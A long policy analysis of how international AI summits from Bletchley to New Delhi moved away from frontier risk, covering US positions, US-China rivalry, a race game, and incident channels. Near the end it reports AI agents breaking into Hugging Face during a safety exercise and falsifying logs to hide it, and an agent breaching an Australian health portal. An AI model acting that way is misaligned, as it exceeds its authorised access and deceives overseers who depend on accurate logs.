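### Safety work beside the declaration

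The New Delhi summit still included work on safety. Bengio presented the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. An OECD panel discussed a second version of the Hiroshima framework, which would include some of the changes outside researchers had recommended. Civil society groups, including AI Safety Connect and The Future Society, held discussions on testing. A recurring problem in these discussions was that new models do so well on existing benchmarks that the scores no longer reveal much about what they can do.

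Fifteen research institutions from India, Africa, Latin America and elsewhere also launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, to carry out safety research and train people for the needs of developing countries. This kind of work best serves both agendas, widening access and reducing risk. Testing advanced models is expensive, and mostly large companies and state institutes can do it. Bharadwaj suggests that the Geneva summit consider an international institution modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, to audit models independently and give developing countries access to the tools.

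### Why the United States endorsed the text

On 20 February, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director and head of the American delegation, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) noted that the leaders' declaration had not yet been released. India published it the next day, with the United States among the signatories. The Indian government attributed the delay to gathering more signatories.

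The American government does not seem to have explained its decision. Brookings infers that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation even though it opposes binding international rules and new international bodies. A comparison with the Paris statement supports this, because the New Delhi declaration calls for international cooperation but leaves out most of what the Americans had reportedly disliked in Paris. It does not contain the words "governance", "inclusive", "diversity", "environment" or "United Nations". It treats energy as a matter of efficiency and includes a promise to respect "national sovereignty". It also creates none of the "bureaucracies and centralized control" that Kratsios had said he opposed.

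Yet Kratsios also advised governments in the same speech against joining "purely symbolic" international efforts (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). A declaration made up of voluntary products comes fairly close to that description, so its wording is probably only part of the reason the United States endorsed it. The United States also wanted India as a partner. On the day of the speech, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance meant to reduce dependence on Chinese supply chains for chips and minerals, and the two governments agreed on an AI partnership that included "pro-innovation" regulation. Refusing to endorse India's declaration a day later would have been awkward.

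Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, was harsher. In Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026), she argued that American support showed the agenda to be "AI-industry approved". Governments with very different attitudes to the industry, including China and the EU, also endorsed it, so American support alone does not prove her point, and the lack of any new duty for companies is better evidence.

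Kratsios also extended Vance's argument against safety rules to poorer countries. He claimed that a focus on "safety and speculative risks" protects incumbents and keeps developing countries from participating fully in the AI economy. But he listed two barriers that developing countries face beyond those of richer ones, a lack of money and a lack of technical skill, and safety rules cause neither.

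### The American export offer

Kratsios defined "real AI sovereignty" as "owning and using best-in-class technology for the benefit of your people". Like Tanner and colleagues, he considered complete self-sufficiency unrealistic. He urged countries to adopt the best available components now, preferably American ones, while their own companies developed alternatives. He promised that American firms could build the infrastructure and that the buyer would own it.

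The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump established in 2025, offers packages of chips, data systems, models and security. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes several additions announced in New Delhi. The Commerce Department would include partner countries' leading AI companies in the packages. A new branch of the Peace Corps would send technical volunteers to help public services use AI. A World Bank fund and several American agencies would help with the cost, and the national standards institute would help develop common standards for AI agents.

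The offer addresses shortages of money and skill more directly than anything in the declaration. It would give countries access and let them keep sensitive data at home, but it includes no assurance that the supply will continue. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, told the summit that every government and hospital running AI needs access to "the turn-on and turn-off button". Bengio said that a country that no longer trusts its partner should prepare a "Plan B". Both men, Mensch most obviously, had a commercial or political stake in alternatives to American suppliers, but events soon gave their worry some support.

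On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the department cited national security and that Anthropic shut off both models for every customer. According to Consensus Drift's *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty*, a commentary on American policy, the company could not check nationality in real time. Eleven days later, Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official who had been part of the delegation in New Delhi, called digital sovereignty a trap and urged countries to innovate within trusted coalitions.

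Even a brief interruption matters when a hospital or a power grid relies on the model. Such an order would cut off a closed model that an American company runs remotely, but a country could keep using an open model it had downloaded onto its own computers. Britain's AI Security Institute, which had been testing the two models, reportedly lost access as well, even though Britain is an American ally.

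## Why agreement on frontier risk faded: the explanations compared

The summit texts changed in stages. Governments added new subjects in Seoul, left frontier risk out in Paris and avoided even the words "risk" and "safety" in New Delhi. They never agreed on a binding rule. This timeline weakens several popular explanations. Causes already present in November 2023, such as the rivalry between the United States and China, can help explain why binding rules never came, but they can't by themselves explain why the texts changed. Nor can a cause that appeared in January 2025 explain what governments did in 2024.

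### What changed before the American election

Britain named the next two hosts on the opening day at Bletchley. The Korea Times' *Korea, France to host next two AI Safety Summits* (2023) reports that South Korea would host the next summit in six months and France the following one in a year. The French presidency's acceptance suggested continuity. In a statement published by the UK government, the presidency welcomed a "work cycle" on the risks that certain frontier models could cause and said France would be happy to host.

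The agenda widened at the next meeting. South Korea's president told the leaders on 21 May 2024 that he was hosting the summit to expand the scope of the discussion (Yoon (2024), in *Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit*). In their declaration, reproduced by the Australian government, the leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals". They also looked forward to the "AI Action Summit", so France, the next host, had already dropped "safety" from the name.

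By then, French officials had told the Washington think tank CSIS that safety would be only one of five topics at France's summit. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* connected this with Macron's recent talk of an AI "battle" over talent, infrastructure, uses, investment and governance. Two months later, Pouget wrote in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* (2024) that France had deprioritised the risks of misuse and loss of control.

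Joe Biden was US president throughout these months. Donald Trump won the election on 5 November 2024 and took office three weeks before the Paris summit.

### The new administration in Washington

Many accounts nevertheless start with Trump. *The Paris Summit*, from the Brussels think tank EPC, has the heading "Then came Trump and Paris: Au Revoir, global AI Safety?" Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, writing for RUSI, thought Paris was partly about "adapting to post-election political realities". Kratsios gave a similar account from the American side in New Delhi, crediting Vance with trying to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity".

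One explanation is that Bletchley depended on American support. Biden's government had issued an executive order on AI just before that summit and backed the British agenda. On this account, the next administration saw talk of safety as a threat to American companies, and other governments dropped the subject to keep the United States involved. This can't be the whole explanation, because the agenda began to change before the election. It had been changing for nine months when Vance called for a change, and Biden's government had endorsed both Seoul texts. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly had also adopted a resolution on "seizing the opportunities" of safe AI for sustainable development, with American and Chinese support.

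The American election explains events after January 2025 better than earlier ones. It accounts for the American refusal to sign in Paris and for the reported demand that the statement leave out existential risk. *The Paris AI Summit*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, attributes Britain's refusal partly to alignment with Washington and partly to an older British preference for lighter rules. If that is right, France may have lost two signatures because of the election, though the British government gave other reasons for not signing.

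It is less clear whether the Americans changed the content of the Paris statement. France's November 2024 plan for the summit had left out loss of control before the new administration took office, so the Americans may have demanded that France remove something it did not intend to include. A different American government might have asked for a paragraph on frontier risk, as Britain in effect did, but nobody can know whether France would have agreed.

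### Rivalry with China

Another common view is that neither the United States nor China will restrain its AI industry while the other presses ahead. *With China and the US locked in an AI race*, a column in the Indian newspaper Mint, observed that each can use the other's acceleration "as an alibi" for not slowing down. People who still hope for international rules often accept this premise. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency to seek guardrails against loss of control, but needs the support of both powers.

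If rivalry between the United States and China explains the loss of agreement, the two should rarely endorse the same text, and less often as their competition grows. There were signs of hostility in Paris, where Vance left the official dinner just before China's vice premier spoke, according to Worldcrunch. But the rivalry is older than the summits. The first Trump administration tightened restrictions on Huawei and other Chinese technology companies between 2018 and 2020, as Ritchie and colleagues recount. *Securing the Future of GenAI*, a 2024 paper on policy and technology, describes China's participation at Bletchley as "highly uncertain" beforehand. Both countries signed there anyway, and again in New Delhi.

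Observers disagree about whether the US and China are moving closer on AI. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) described the May 2026 meeting of the two presidents as making their approach to AI more pragmatic. Three months later, Brookings published *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Rivalry does not stop the two governments from talking or endorsing general statements, but it matters more when an agreement would require them to give something up.

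### When a state prefers to race

A simple game with invented numbers shows why. Two states, A and B, each decide whether to hold back their most advanced AI or to race. If both hold back, each gets 6 points from AI that it develops slowly and safely. A state that races alone gains 3 points from its lead, and the other loses 4 by falling behind. Each state that races also creates a danger that lowers both states' scores by 1 point. A's points come first in each cell.

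| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| **A races** | 8, 1 | 4, 4 |

Racing gets A 8 points instead of 6 if B holds back, and 4 instead of 1 if B races. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 4 points each, although they would each have got 6 if both had held back.

A state prefers racing alone to mutual restraint whenever it gains more from the lead than it loses from the danger its own racing creates. Suppose the danger from each racing state subtracts 3.5 points instead of 1. A lone racer then gets 5.5, less than the 6 it would get from mutual restraint, so each state will hold back if it trusts the other to do the same. If it expects the other to race, it will still race. If the danger subtracts 5 points, each state does better by holding back, whatever the other does.

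Verification can change the result even if the danger stays the same. If the cost is again 1 point, inspectors may catch a state racing in secret early enough for the other to catch up. A state that cheats then gets 8 points if it escapes detection and 4, as in an open race, if it is caught. With a 50 percent chance of detection, cheating brings 6 points on average, the same as honest restraint. At 75 percent it brings only 5, so a state that expects the other to comply will comply too.

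A state that expects to win the race will refuse even a perfectly verified agreement to hold back. If A is sure of keeping its 3-point lead when both race, it gets 7 points from racing, more than from the agreement. The United States, whose companies have the strongest models, may see its position this way.

No summit text provides for inspecting what states do. Governments would have had to rely on their intelligence agencies to detect cheating, so it isn't surprising that they accepted no binding limits. The game is much less useful for explaining why they stopped *describing* the risks, because a government loses none of its lead by writing that a model could help terrorists make a biological weapon.

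The result also depends on how much a lead is worth. *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* (Kulacki, 2025) disputes the claim that whoever wins the race to superintelligence will dominate the world. If the two countries want different things from AI, being ahead may bring much less than they assume. If a lead were worth half a point, racing alone would bring 5.5 points, and two states that trusted each other could hold back without inspectors.

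### Investment and the fear of missing it

Governments may have shifted their attention away from frontier risk because they came to see AI mainly as a source of growth. Anda Bologa of the think tank CEPA argues that they now treat it "less as a hazard to contain and more as an economic asset to win". Investors can choose among many countries, so a government may fear that dwelling on danger will lose it a data centre to neighbours offering land, power and subsidies. Before the Paris summit, Robert Whitfield of the One World Trust warned in *The AI Safety Summit process* of a real risk that governments would sideline safety in favour of national growth.

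If this explanation is right, governments should soften their language when they most want investment, whoever is in power in Washington. Europe is a good test. By CEPA's figures, it has less than 5 percent of the world's AI computing power, and only a fifth of EU businesses used AI in 2025. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, attended all four summits. In the podcast *From Bletchley Park to Delhi and What Comes Next* (Singh and Cuéllar, 2026), he said that Europe's privacy law had given people the impression that Europeans saw themselves primarily as regulators. In Paris, the French wanted to show that they also expected to build AI and profit from it. The investments that Macron and von der Leyen announced there and their promise to simplify European rules fit this explanation well.

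Britain moved the same way. Its new government promised in 2024 to regulate the development of the most powerful models, but had not done so when Ritchie and colleagues wrote. In January 2025 it published an AI Opportunities Action Plan. According to a Politico report relayed by Investor.bg's *Как глобалните усилия за безопасност на изкуствения интелект се обърнаха*, the British delegation in New Delhi promoted the country as a destination for talent and investment. Even the *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a foreword in which a British minister presents a shared understanding of AI as a way to build trust, enable adoption and "deliver prosperity for all".

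But the wish for growth was not new. Britain announced in 2021 that it wanted to become "a global AI superpower", and two years later it hosted the summit with the strongest warnings. Europe's retreat from regulation was also only partial. Five months after Paris, the EU published its code of practice for the most capable models, with more precise risk requirements than any summit text. European governments seem to have changed what they said at summits more than what they required of frontier developers.

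### Hosts with a free hand

Hosts could change the summits' subject because nothing obliged them to keep it on frontier risk. Britain chose the next hosts without a contest and left them no secretariat. France welcomed the work on frontier risk when it agreed to host, but six months later it was planning a summit with a different focus. Peter Wildeford, an AI forecaster, gave a simple explanation in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, writing that France's goal was to move the topic from safety to AI's opportunities.

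If hosts' freedom to set the agenda is the main cause, the agenda should change sharply with each new host and resemble that host's priorities. Both happened at the Seoul, Paris and New Delhi summits.

A summit can widen its agenda without dropping anything, though. Before the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues compared three possible scopes. Governments could discuss only the safety of advanced AI, as at Bletchley, add its opportunities, as in Seoul, or also include subjects with no special connection to advanced systems, such as general misinformation. The third scope was closer to the French approach and might draw the summits into existing quarrels over social media. They proposed keeping advanced AI as a separate track, with an agenda set by the leading AI countries, and letting each host choose the subjects for a second track. The Seoul summit had shown that this could work, since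 its ministers wrote at length about innovation and still described severe risks more precisely than the Bletchley signatories had.

The hosts' freedom to set the agenda explains how governments could drop a subject, but not why three successive hosts all moved away from a narrow focus on safety. With only three cases, this could be chance, but it seems more likely that the hosts shared an interest in growth and that the format let them act on it.

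A secretariat could have put the ministers' threshold proposals on the Paris programme and asked who was writing them, but it could not have made governments want them. The UN has far more permanent institutional support than the summits do, yet Komaitis (2026), in *The Internet Had a North Star*, found only "polite consensus on the surface" at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI governance in July 2026, while participants disagreed about what governance was supposed to achieve.

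### More governments with other concerns

Agreement on frontier risk may have faded because more governments joined. Most countries have no frontier developer and many have more urgent problems, so a text that suits all of them will say little about the most capable models. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* links the earlier summits' tight focus to their limited participation and describes Paris as AI's equivalent of the UN climate conferences. Cuéllar accepted that wider participation had changed the conversation but did not regret it. In New Delhi he heard people discuss crop yields and public services, and he thought the rest of the world would join a safety agenda only if it covered such matters.

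The dates do not fit this explanation well. The ministers' group in Seoul was slightly smaller than the Bletchley group when it widened the agenda, and France chose the Paris summit's topics well before most of the newcomers had seen a draft. Newcomers did not cause the trouble in Paris either. Hallam (2025), in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, noted that China signed but the UK and the US did not, although all three had signed at Bletchley.

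No smaller group of governments is known to have issued its own statement on severe risks in Paris or New Delhi, though one could have done so if the number of participants were the obstacle. That number probably mattered most in New Delhi, where India wanted as many endorsements as possible and wrote a text that almost anyone could accept. But hosts choose whom to invite and how many signatures to seek, so the numbers grew partly because the hosts planned it.

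### Doubts about the danger

Experts disagree about how likely severe harm from AI is, and a government that hears conflicting advice may prefer to discuss something else. Anne Bouverot, who organised the Paris summit, relied on such doubts when she said there was no evidence that AI could escape human control. Some specialists also wanted the change. Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI called the Paris declaration a "welcome shift" from a focus on existential threats.

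There was also considerable agreement, including between China and the West. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) records that Chinese and Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety called for red lines that would, if crossed, "mandate immediate termination of an AI system". *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) lists autonomous replication and deception of regulators among the red lines they later agreed on. Scientists who attend such meetings are likely to be more worried than their colleagues, so their agreement does not show a consensus across the field.

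The larger problem with this explanation is that the doubts were strongest at the beginning, when governments wrote their strongest text. After Paris, Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that scepticism about very powerful AI was weakening even among experts who had dismissed it, because models were passing one difficult test after another. If governments had been following the evidence, their warnings should have become firmer between 2023 and 2026. Disagreement gave them an excuse to move on from frontier risk, but it probably did not cause the shift.

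It may do more to explain the lack of binding rules. In the game above, a state's best choice depends on how much danger it thinks racing creates, so two governments with different advisers can disagree about whether restraint is worthwhile. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress on global rules may become politically possible only in a crisis, "when the costs of inaction become too great to ignore". A crisis might persuade governments that the danger from racing is closer to 5 points than 1.

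### Was there much agreement to lose?

A sceptic would say that governments agreed on very little at Bletchley, so all these explanations start from a mistake. Hedges such as "potential" and "as appropriate" let each government read the declaration in its own way. The chair's statement, published by the UK government, described the declaration as "an initial mutual understanding" of frontier AI and its risks.

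The agreement mostly held in Seoul when governments tried to be specific, which suggests it was more than verbal. Of the 28 countries that signed at Bletchley, 25 endorsed the ministers' more exact account of severe risks. They included India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria, so support extended beyond rich American allies. These governments had agreed on a description of the danger, and that description later disappeared.

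The sceptic is right that the agreement did not extend to action. No government had agreed to give anything up, and no thresholds were ready when they were due. The Bletchley text recorded a real but shallow agreement, which a new host could drop without breaking any promise that the other participants would fight to keep.

### China's signatures

China endorsed the Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi texts but neither of the Seoul ones. Its absence from the Seoul leaders' declaration is easy to explain, because it was not invited to the leaders' session and the leaders promised to protect "democratic values". The summits have run on what *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) calls "twin tracks", a large one that includes China and a smaller one for American allies.

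Why China didn't sign the ministers' statement is harder to explain, because Chinese officials attended in person and joined the discussions on safety, according to the UK government. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji’s participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, also lists China among the participants. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada wrote that Chinese representatives signed a ministerial statement, but the official list of signatories doesn't include China. The ministers' text doesn't contain the words "democratic values", so those words can't be why China didn't sign.

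| Explanation | What it suggests China would do | Summits it fits |
|---|---|---|
| New US administration | Sign when Washington steps back | Paris |
| Rivalry | Avoid texts that Washington backs | Seoul, Paris |
| Investment | Sign texts about growth and access | Paris, New Delhi |
| Host freedom | Respond to how the host treats it | Unclear |
| Wider membership | Prefer large gatherings | Paris, New Delhi |
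| Expert disagreement | No clear prediction | – |
| Sceptical view | Sign vague texts and avoid specific ones | All four |

The investment explanation fits Seoul poorly, because the ministers there wrote chapters on innovation and inclusivity and China still did not sign. Membership can't explain why Bletchley and Seoul ended differently, because the two groups were nearly the same size. Being kept at a distance may have annoyed Beijing in Seoul, but China signed at Bletchley even though Britain had left it off the list for the second day.

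The sceptical view fits the evidence best. Only the Seoul ministers planned thresholds and promoted outside testing of frontier models, while the other three texts placed almost no demands on China. China's response to agreements on military AI was similar. According to DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use*, it joined about 60 countries in a modest call to action in The Hague in 2023 but did not endorse a more concrete text a year later. The second meeting was also in Seoul, so the host may have mattered too, although Britain and the Netherlands, like South Korea, are American allies.

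China also has positive reasons to sign. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, announced two weeks before Bletchley, emphasised national sovereignty and the equal right of all countries to develop AI. About 100 states have since taken part in a related group on building AI capacity, according to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Just Security describes a Chinese strategy of posing as the champion of multilateralism in opposition to American export controls. The Paris statement suited that strategy, especially once the United States had refused to sign it. The Chinese government does not seem to have explained its absence from the Seoul list, so this account of its motives is an inference from a handful of cases.

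### Did companies lobby for the change?

Critics often blame the technology companies. The European's *Has Big Tech hijacked the AI summits?* argues that growth and commercial opportunity have displaced safety and that academics "are being edged out". It is an opinion piece and infers the companies' influence from the summits' outcomes. But company executives also attended Bletchley, where governments issued their strongest warning, so the companies' presence alone is not enough to produce a weak text.

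No published meeting record, company comment on a draft or negotiator's account appears to show a company asking a government to leave frontier risk out of the Paris or New Delhi summit texts. Companies do try to influence AI rules outside the summits, as they did when they opposed California's 2024 safety bill. They also did not all want the same thing, since Anthropic's chief executive publicly complained that the Paris summit had neglected the risks.

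Some companies may avoid rules without having to lobby against them. Mint's column put the AI investment expected from American technology giants in 2026 at about $650 billion and argued that the White House has little desire for rules that might slow such a boom. Kulacki's account suggests that technology leaders influence governments less directly, by promoting the story of a desperate race with China. A government that believes the story will value a lead more, which makes restraint less attractive in the game above. Both suggestions are plausible, but neither is evidence of lobbying over a summit text, and the first is hard to tell apart from a government's own wish for growth.

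### Which explanation fits which step

| Step | Explanations that fit | Explanations that fit poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul adds innovation and inclusivity, May 2024 | Host freedom, investment | New US administration, wider membership |
| France makes safety one of five topics, by May 2024 | Host freedom, investment | New US administration |
| Paris statement omits frontier risk, February 2025 | Host freedom, investment, new US administration | Wider membership, expert disagreement |
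| New Delhi text avoids "risk" and "safety", February 2026 | Host freedom, investment, new US administration, wider membership | Rivalry, expert disagreement |
| No binding rule at any summit | Rivalry without verification, expert disagreement, shallow agreement from the start | New US administration |

The most likely explanation combines several causes. Hosts who wanted growth used their freedom over the agenda to move it away from frontier risk, starting while Biden was in office. The Trump administration then made it harder to move it back. Rivalry contributed less to this shift than to the lack of binding rules. It would probably have prevented such rules even if every host had kept to the Bletchley agenda.

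The evidence cannot show how much each cause contributed. Macron was free to choose the summit's focus and strongly wanted investment, so France's choice doesn't show whether a host with less to gain would have kept the focus on safety. Frontier risk may have dropped out of the Paris statement because of French plans, American demands or both. In New Delhi, India had its own reasons to prefer access, wanted the United States to sign and sought support from as many other governments as possible. Each of these was a reason to adopt the same text.

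Dated drafts of the Paris and New Delhi texts, with each government's comments, would settle much of this by showing whether a passage on frontier risk ever existed and who asked to remove it. A draft of the Paris statement leaked on the first morning of the summit, and according to Ó hÉigeartaigh it already made only the most cursory reference to the aims of Bletchley. The leak came a day before Vance spoke, but American officials could have made their demands in private before then.

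## Small groups or universal forums for governing advanced AI

No fixed group of governments was responsible for frontier risk at the summits, so nobody could insist on keeping it on the agenda when the hosts lost interest. Governments could give that responsibility to the few states that control the most advanced AI or to a forum open to all, and in 2026 they tried both. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI governance in July, and in September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents.

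### Who would belong to a small group

A small group would consist of states that can directly affect what frontier developers build. Velasco and colleagues suggested choosing members by their AI capabilities, their legal authority over leading developers, their concentration of talent or their regulatory frameworks. Membership would depend heavily on the criterion. If members needed authority over the strongest developers, the group might include little more than the United States and China. If regulation counted, the EU would have a strong claim because it has detailed rules for frontier companies, though few such companies of its own. Velasco and colleagues would also give the leading companies a place, perhaps as observers.

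A universal forum admits every state, whether or not it has an AI industry. The G7, the G20 and a new organisation led by China fall between small groups and universal forums.

### The case for a small group

Small groups can decide faster. If a forum works by consensus and each member independently has a 99 percent chance of accepting a proposal, the chance that all accept it is 98 percent with two members, 82 percent with 20, and only 14 percent with all 193 members of the UN. The last figure is too low because real governments negotiate in blocs and trade favours. But *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Annalena Baerbock, then president of the UN General Assembly, said in Geneva that agreement among 193 states is "almost impossible". The General Assembly can also vote by majority, but a majority of states without frontier developers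 cannot make the few that have them comply.

Verification and secrecy also favour a small group. To check a limit on advanced AI, inspectors might need to see data centres, training records and test results. Some of that information is commercially valuable, and some could help an attacker. Each additional government with access could leak it, and leaks are harder to trace in a large group.

However, a small group decides quickly only if its members can agree, and these two are each other's main rival. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former American security official, thought the September summit's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow, according to VOA, the American state-funded broadcaster.

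The members of a small group might also use it to protect their own position. In June 2026 the US government cut foreigners off from two of Anthropic's models, and a two-country arrangement would give the countries that depended on those models no more say in such decisions. The group's coverage could also shrink, because a model that anyone can download will run in countries that never joined.

### The case for a universal forum

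The main practical argument for a universal forum is that it covers every country. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) argues that individual countries struggle to constrain AI because data and models cross borders, yet no country can escape the effects. It calls for a framework centred on the UN. Most of the paper's contributors come from Chinese companies and institutes, and the Chinese government also favours a central role for the UN, but the argument about borders doesn't depend on who makes it. Australia has said that an agent built by OpenAI, an American company, breached an Australian government health data portal. An agreement between only the United States and China would not oblige anyone to warn Australia.

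The argument from legitimacy is that people should have some say in rules that affect them. Governments are also more likely to report incidents, admit inspectors and enforce the rules if they helped write them. A country left out of the talks might offer itself as a place where developers can avoid the rules.

Membership does not guarantee influence, though. Baerbock was answering a question about how the UN could give developing countries real power instead of "a performative seat at the table". A universal forum may also spend its time on what most members want, which may not be frontier risk. Near-universal membership is less urgent for limits on development than for limits on use. The United States and China have most of the world's AI computing infrastructure, so an agreement between them could cover most frontier development from the start, but it would not cover a criminal in a third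 country using a finished model.

These arguments suggest dividing the work. The states with frontier developers could start on limits and inspections, while a wider forum handled access to AI, heard from countries that had suffered harm and questioned the smaller group about its conduct. Baerbock herself did not want to wait for universal agreement and said groups of countries could act first, as they had on climate change and human rights, according to Donmez (2026).

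### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

Washington and Beijing held official talks on AI before Donald Trump returned to office. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the American side, led by the White House National Security Council and the State Department, treated the talks as a specialised channel for managing risk, while China saw them more as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier dialogues on climate.

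Trump and Xi Jinping revived the subject in Beijing in May 2026. By then, trade negotiators were handling AI on both sides because, according to Fudan University, they already met often. The university expected the talks to lean towards trade matters such as export controls. In July, Quartz (2026) cited a Reuters report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American delegation.

At the end of Xi's visit to Washington in late September, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. China's foreign ministry confirmed both, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. But Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it wasn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel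 or what each side would tell the other.

Neither arrangement limits what either country may build. Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open up its technology to a rival that was at least a year behind (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Xi spoke more about control and said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI in human hands.

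Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, for an hour, at a summit of Asia-Pacific economies in Shenzhen. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The first phrase is much broader than the second, because choosing a target for a single drone is a military decision but may not be a major action. "Involved" is also vague, since an officer who approves a hundred targets an hour is involved in each of them.

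China's account was more general. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua reported Xi as saying that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it "under human control". Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the military agreement would work.

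Trump also said the two had agreed on some "joint guardrails" and would work on "reasonable regulations", but not ones that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*). He gave no details. Three days before the meeting, his Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad.

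Shenzhen therefore added a promise about weapons, which the summits had avoided, but left open the practical questions about the incident channel. Experts whom VOA interviewed beforehand had modest hopes. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the realistic goal was for each country to explain how it saw the risks and what it could do about them at home.

### What an incident notification would need

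Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, and the agent gets onto the internet and enters a Chinese hospital's computer network. Four things have to go right for a warning to reach Beijing in time to help.

The American government must first learn that an incident has happened. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the United States and China would both need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. New York's new law will require such reports within 72 hours, but companies will send them to the state, not the federal government, and three days is a long wait if an incident has disabled a hospital's computers. The company itself may also be unaware of an incident. According to a Reuters report cited by VOA, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and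 falsified logs to try to hide the break-in. To detect such incidents, a company would need records that its agents cannot alter.

The two governments also need to agree on what triggers a notice. Triolo thought a likely trigger was an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If agents made, say, 200 unauthorised entries a year and two caused serious harm, Triolo's trigger would produce 200 notices, and officials might stop reading them carefully. Chan's would produce two, both after the damage had begun. A compromise would be to require notice of any unauthorised entry into listed systems, such as hospitals and power grids, even if it had not yet caused harm.

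The warning also has to reach someone with the technical knowledge to act on it. Triolo suggested dedicated technical staff, perhaps in the countries' existing AI safety institutions. Trade negotiators may have arranged the channel, but they could not tell a hospital how to remove an AI agent from its network. Melanie Sisson of Brookings said that word of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* warns that the leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process" without agencies able to evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise action.

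Finally, the sender has to protect its secrets while telling the other side enough to act. The hospital needs to know when the agent entered, which machines it reached and how to recognise it, but it does not need the model itself or the company's training methods. Sharing is harder if the agent got in through a previously unknown software flaw. The hospital cannot fix the flaw without learning about it, but Chinese intelligence could then use it against American computers before anyone repaired them. The two governments could agree to report such flaws to the software's maker at the same time, which would shorten the period of danger but not eliminate the risk. Triolo thought the channel's durability would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

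A government that had ordered an attack might use even a good channel to report it falsely as an accident. The recipient could compare the notice with its own records but might never be certain of the sender's intentions. Sisson distinguished accidents during research from deliberate attacks, and a channel is much better suited to accidents. Its great advantage is that neither country gives up any of its lead in AI by sending a warning, so the rivalry that blocks binding limits is less of an obstacle.

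### The first UN Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue by consensus in 2025, in the same resolution as its scientific panel. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 countries, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026).

In the six months before the meeting, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. According to the UN's announcement, carried by IT-Online, governments were the only group that put capacity-building (help with skills, computing power and access) first. Most of the other groups put safety first. Governments decide what the UN does, so this ranking helps explain why a universal forum may move towards access even when many of the people it consults are more worried about safety. The ranking does not show that governments think safety is unimportant,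 and people who send submissions to the UN are not a representative sample.

In their statements in Geneva, the EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in human rights law, but the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, did not mention human rights, and neither did Japan or Türkiye. According to EJIL: Talk!, the statements also contained very little about which forum should prevent AI from becoming a danger to peace or security, and wider access was the only recurring theme that could produce commitments.

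The Dialogue could not have adopted binding rules. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes it as a platform for discussing cooperation and sharing good practice. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called at the meeting for a pledge on children's safety. The most definite result was that the talks would continue, as more than 500 submissions had asked. The second session is due in New York in May 2027.

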